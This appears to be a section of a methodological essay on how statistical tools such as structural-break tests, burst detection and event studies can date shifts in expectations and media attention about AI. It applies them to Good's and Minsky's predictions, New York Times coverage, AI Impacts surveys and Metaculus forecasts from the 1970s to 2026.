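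Noise makes the date less certain. In the series 34, 25, 36, 25, 24, 15, 26, 15, the two halves still average 30 and 20, but the total is 191 for a break after the third value, 204 after the fourth and about 211 after the fifth. The method picks the break after the third value, though the other two fit almost as well. A researcher should therefore report a range of dates. Casini and Perron note that a common way of calculating this range makes it too narrow when the break is small. A more reliable method can produce a range as long as the whole series.

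A steady trend can also look like a break. If a group predicts the same arrival date in eight annual surveys, its horizon falls steadily from 30 years to 23. Placing a break in the middle reduces the sum of squared deviations from 42 to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. Searching the arrival dates instead would avoid this mistake, but if people always say "twenty years", the arrival dates rise steadily too, so it is safer to look at both series or to use a model that allows for a trend.

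### Several breaks

Expectations about AI may have changed more than once since the 1950s. Bai and Perron (1998) developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*. The researcher sets a minimum length for each period. A computer then calculates the squared errors for every possible stretch of the series (at most 36 stretches in a series of eight values) and, for each number of breaks, finds the combination of stretches with the smallest total.

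Adding a break never makes a model fit the data worse, so the researcher has to test whether the fit improves enough to justify it. Casini and Perron recommend testing first for any number of breaks up to a limit, such as five. If that test finds at least one, the researcher can then test whether adding another improves the fit enough. Starting with a test for a single break can miss a boom followed by a slump and another boom. If horizons went from 20 years to 40 and back to 20, for example, no single date would divide them into two clearly different periods.

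This method suits long series with regular measurements, such as a newspaper's yearly share of articles on AI or a monthly forecast from Metaculus. It works badly near the ends of a series because one side of the break has too few values. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends searching only between the points 15% and 85% of the way through. In the *New York Times* series from 1986 to 2016, that would limit the search to about 1989 to 2011.

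### Bursts in word counts

*Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced a method for finding periods when a topic suddenly becomes more common in emails, articles or other documents. In the simplest version, a topic is always in either a normal state or a burst. For documents that arrive in batches, such as yearly volumes, the normal rate is the topic's average share over the whole period, and the researcher sets the burst rate as a multiple of it. The method finds the sequence of states that best fits the counts, but applies a penalty each time a burst begins, so that one slightly unusual year doesn't count as a burst.

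Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles a year, and the number about AI in each of eight years is 4, 5, 12, 6, 14, 13, 5 and 5. The average is 8, and the researcher sets the burst rate at double that, or 16. The method measures fit by the logarithm of the probability of each count. The year with 12 articles fits the burst rate better than the average rate by 0.3, which is less than the penalty for starting a burst, the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. The years with 14 and 13 fit better by 1.7 and 1.0. Their total of 2.7 exceeds the penalty, so the method reports one burst, in the fifth and sixth years. If the researcher had set the burst rate at three times the average, the method would have found no burst.

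Kleinberg checked that his method wasn't finding patterns in noise by making 100 versions of his own email archive with the messages shuffled among their arrival times. The bursts in the real archive had a total strength almost 15 times the average for the shuffled versions.

But a real burst in a word's use doesn't always reflect a burst of interest in its subject. Kleinberg found that "data" and "base" burst in the late 1970s in the titles of papers at two database conferences, largely because many researchers then wrote "database" as two words. A count of "artificial intelligence" could similarly fall because researchers gave their work another name. Burst detection suits newspaper archives and other large collections of dated text, and it can date a change in attention. It could date a change in expectations only if someone had first labelled the articles by what they predicted.

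### Event studies

An event study tests whether something changed around a known date. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes it as a way to measure how a specific event affects a company's value. The researcher estimates the return a share would normally have had over a few days and subtracts it from the actual return. If a share usually rises as much as the market, and it rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%, the event may account for the other 3%.

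*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this to 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It sorts companies by how closely their shares had followed AI-related returns in the previous 13 weeks. From the day before a release to the day after, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1%, after adjusting for market movements. The difference was about 0.3% for 36 releases by other developers.

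The choice of dates can affect such results. This study's calendar lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 under 27 January 2025, when the American market reacted, a week after its release. Choosing a date because prices moved that day guarantees a reaction. Björkegren sensibly measures bond yields from 15 business days before each release, since starting early can catch leaked information, but a longer window also includes more unrelated news.

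Event studies work for daily prices and for forecasts that people can revise at any time, but not for surveys taken a year or more apart, because many events fall between two surveys.

### How a date can go wrong

Publication lag can make a change seem later than it was. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the latest large survey they cited was from October 2023. A historian who dated results by publication would place the fourth survey's median almost two years too late. It is better to use the date when people answered the questions or, for a book, when the author wrote it.

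Two surveys can show that expectations changed between them, but not exactly when, and they can miss a change that reversed before the second survey. The forecast date for HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But the small group of researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave a date 14 years later in 2019 than they had in 2016. That difference could be due to chance, or expectations may have moved later and then earlier again before the 2022 survey.

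A change in the makeup of the data can produce a convincing break at the wrong date. Interviews from 2011 and 2012 account for about a third of AI Impacts' collection of predictions, so a search for breaks could easily pick one of those years because the mix of people changed then. A historian who combined abstracts of *New York Times* articles from before 1986 with full articles from later years would find a sudden rise in 1986, because full articles contain more words.

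The last danger is choosing a break date after seeing the history. If someone tests ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk would be lower, but still well above 5%. Hansen describes tests that allow for this by taking the strongest result from all candidate dates and comparing it with a stricter threshold.

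No formula can make the same correction when a historian reads the sources. The four shifts below are candidates because writers had already noticed them. A historian who looks for a loss of confidence in 1973 will probably find letters that express one, but she might have found similar letters from 1965 if she had looked. She should search other years just as carefully.

### The early 1970s

The table shows the last observation before each apparent change and the first one after it.

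| Record | What it measures | Last before | First after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's predictions | Arrival of a very capable machine | 1962 | 1970 |
| Minsky's statements | Arrival of human-level AI | 1967 | 1981 |
| *The New York Times*, the 1980s decline | Attention | 1986 | 1987 |
| *The New York Times*, the later rise | Attention | 2008 | 2010 |
| AIMS surveys of the public | Arrival of sentient AI | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 |
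| AI Impacts surveys of researchers | Arrival of HLMI | August 2022 | October 2023 |

The narrowest interval for the 1970s comes from Good's two predictions, which are eight years apart, compared with 14 for Minsky's two statements. Good moved his predicted date later at some time between 1962 and 1970, before the funding cuts that writers usually associate with the first AI winter, though he may have had a more powerful machine in mind when he made the later prediction.

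The next sign of doubt came from a funder, Britain's Science Research Council, whose chairman was already writing to Lighthill in September 1971, though the council's doubts may have been older. The 1972 poll can't date a change in researchers' views, because nobody is known to have asked the same question earlier.

American funding cuts may have followed from limits that Congress placed on military research rather than from lower expectations of AI. Researchers may have stopped publishing optimistic dates without changing their minds, or most of them may never have been as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. There are too few observations to show that the typical researcher's expectations changed in the early 1970s, let alone in which year.

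### The late 1980s

AI researchers seem to have begun to worry about three years before *New York Times* coverage of AI started to decline. In 1984, Drew McDermott described unease among his experienced colleagues, while market researchers were still forecasting rapid growth. The share of the newspaper's articles that were about AI began to fall in 1987, and complaints about slow progress peaked there in 1988.

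The newspaper series is a weak basis for an exact date, because it begins only a year before the decline. It can't show whether coverage had been higher in 1984 or 1985, and Hansen's rule would exclude 1987 from a formal search. The decline also continued until 1995, so a method that looks for a sudden change in level would probably place a break somewhere in the middle of it, in a year when nothing in particular had happened.

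The evidence therefore doesn't support a narrower date than "the middle to late 1980s". This is also only the date of a disappointment with expert systems, which may not have changed people's views on human-level machines. Coverage may also have fallen partly because companies and researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence".

### The rise in coverage from 2009

Fast and Horvitz date the rise in AI coverage in *The New York Times* to late 2009 and call its cause unclear. One possible cause they mention is that neural networks had begun to do well in language and perception. Another is a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California on the long-term future of AI. The story could explain a brief burst of coverage, but a single meeting seems unlikely to have kept coverage growing for years.

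Their published series is yearly, so it can't show whether a rise began in November 2009 or February 2010. For the wider press, the date is much less certain, because other studies put the start of the boom between 2014 and 2016. Some of the disagreement may come from how the charts are drawn. When coverage grows by a similar percentage each year, the early growth looks flat next to the latest figures, so the boom seems to start later in a chart that ends in 2018 than in one that ends in 2012. Plotting the logarithm of coverage solves this, because steady percentage growth appears as a straight line and a real change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

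Newspaper coverage of AI increased before researchers' forecasts changed. In surveys over the next seven years, researchers did not predict earlier dates for human-level AI. Optimistic and pessimistic articles also both increased. The evidence supports a rise in attention from about 2009, at least in one newspaper, but not a change in when people expected human-level AI.

### Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

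The best-documented change in expected dates is between two surveys by Grace and colleagues, one that closed on 3 August 2022 and one that opened on 5 October 2023. In the 14 months between them, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues compared the two sets of answers using Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers, and found a p-value of 0.0001 among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

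That test shows that the two groups of respondents gave different answers, but it doesn't show that the series has a structural break. AI Impacts has published only four surveys, too few for the shuffling check to be useful. Even if the first two medians were high and the last two low, random shuffling would separate them as cleanly in two of the six possible orders of high and low, or 33% of the time. The change from 2022 to 2023 could be a sudden shift or the fastest part of a longer trend.

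OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If opinion had moved steadily through the 14 months, the 13 years would divide like this:

| Period | Share of the interval | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 28% | 3.6 years |
| From ChatGPT to GPT-4 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| After GPT-4 | 48% | 6.2 years |

The surveys are equally consistent with this pattern and with a single jump in December 2022 or March 2023. Grace and colleagues also mention two widely publicised letters about AI safety and new government interest in regulation. Respondents may have reacted to the models, to public excitement about them, or to well-known colleagues who said they were worried.

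Other records help only a little in dating the change. Between late 2021 and spring 2023, Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner. If the public and researchers changed their minds at the same time, they did so where the two intervals overlap, between August 2022 and spring 2023. But there is no strong reason to assume this, and the overlap may still include GPT-4's release. News articles about AI were on average six times as common after ChatGPT's release as before it, but that release was chosen in advance as the dividing line. The two averages would look the same if most of the rise had come in March 2023.

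Some expectations had changed years before ChatGPT. Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a date for AI writing a bestseller that was 25 years earlier than the date given by those surveyed in 2016. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that progress in language mattered for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would explain why their forecasts for HLMI changed only after their forecasts for writing had.

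A daily record of the same people's forecasts could narrow the date further. So could a survey that was open when an important model appeared, since a researcher could compare answers from before and after the release. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey allows such a comparison, because METR published its result for Mythos while people were still responding. The comparison would have to allow for differences between people who reply promptly and people who need reminders.

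### Whether expectations shifted again in 2025 and 2026

The date Metaculus forecast for AGI was eight years earlier in 2025 than in 2023. But in the 2026 collection of individual forecasts, most revisions in 2025 moved the date later, and most in early 2026 moved it earlier. The expert panel's average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while the public's barely changed.

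Some of these records may not conflict. Two yearly Metaculus figures can't show whether the forecast fell throughout the period or fell sharply in 2024 and then rose a little. A person can also expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting AGI sooner.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that expected dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and that this agreement strengthens the evidence for the shift. Their conclusion is reasonable for the last five years, but it provides little evidence about 2025, because their survey data end in October 2023 and a five-year comparison can hide a one-year reversal. The methods are also less independent than they look, since Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and models before they answer.

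It is too early to test formally for a new shift. Under Hansen's rule, a test on a monthly series from January 2020 to September 2026 could not place a break after about August 2025. Tests for a single break also tend to miss patterns such as a move to later dates in 2025 followed by a move to earlier dates in 2026. The best evidence for a new shift comes from a small group of forecasters, chosen for their track records, whose forecasts moved towards earlier dates in the first four months of 2026. AI Impacts has not published a survey of researchers from 2025 or 2026, and the expert panel would have to answer its AGI question again to show whether its members had changed their minds.
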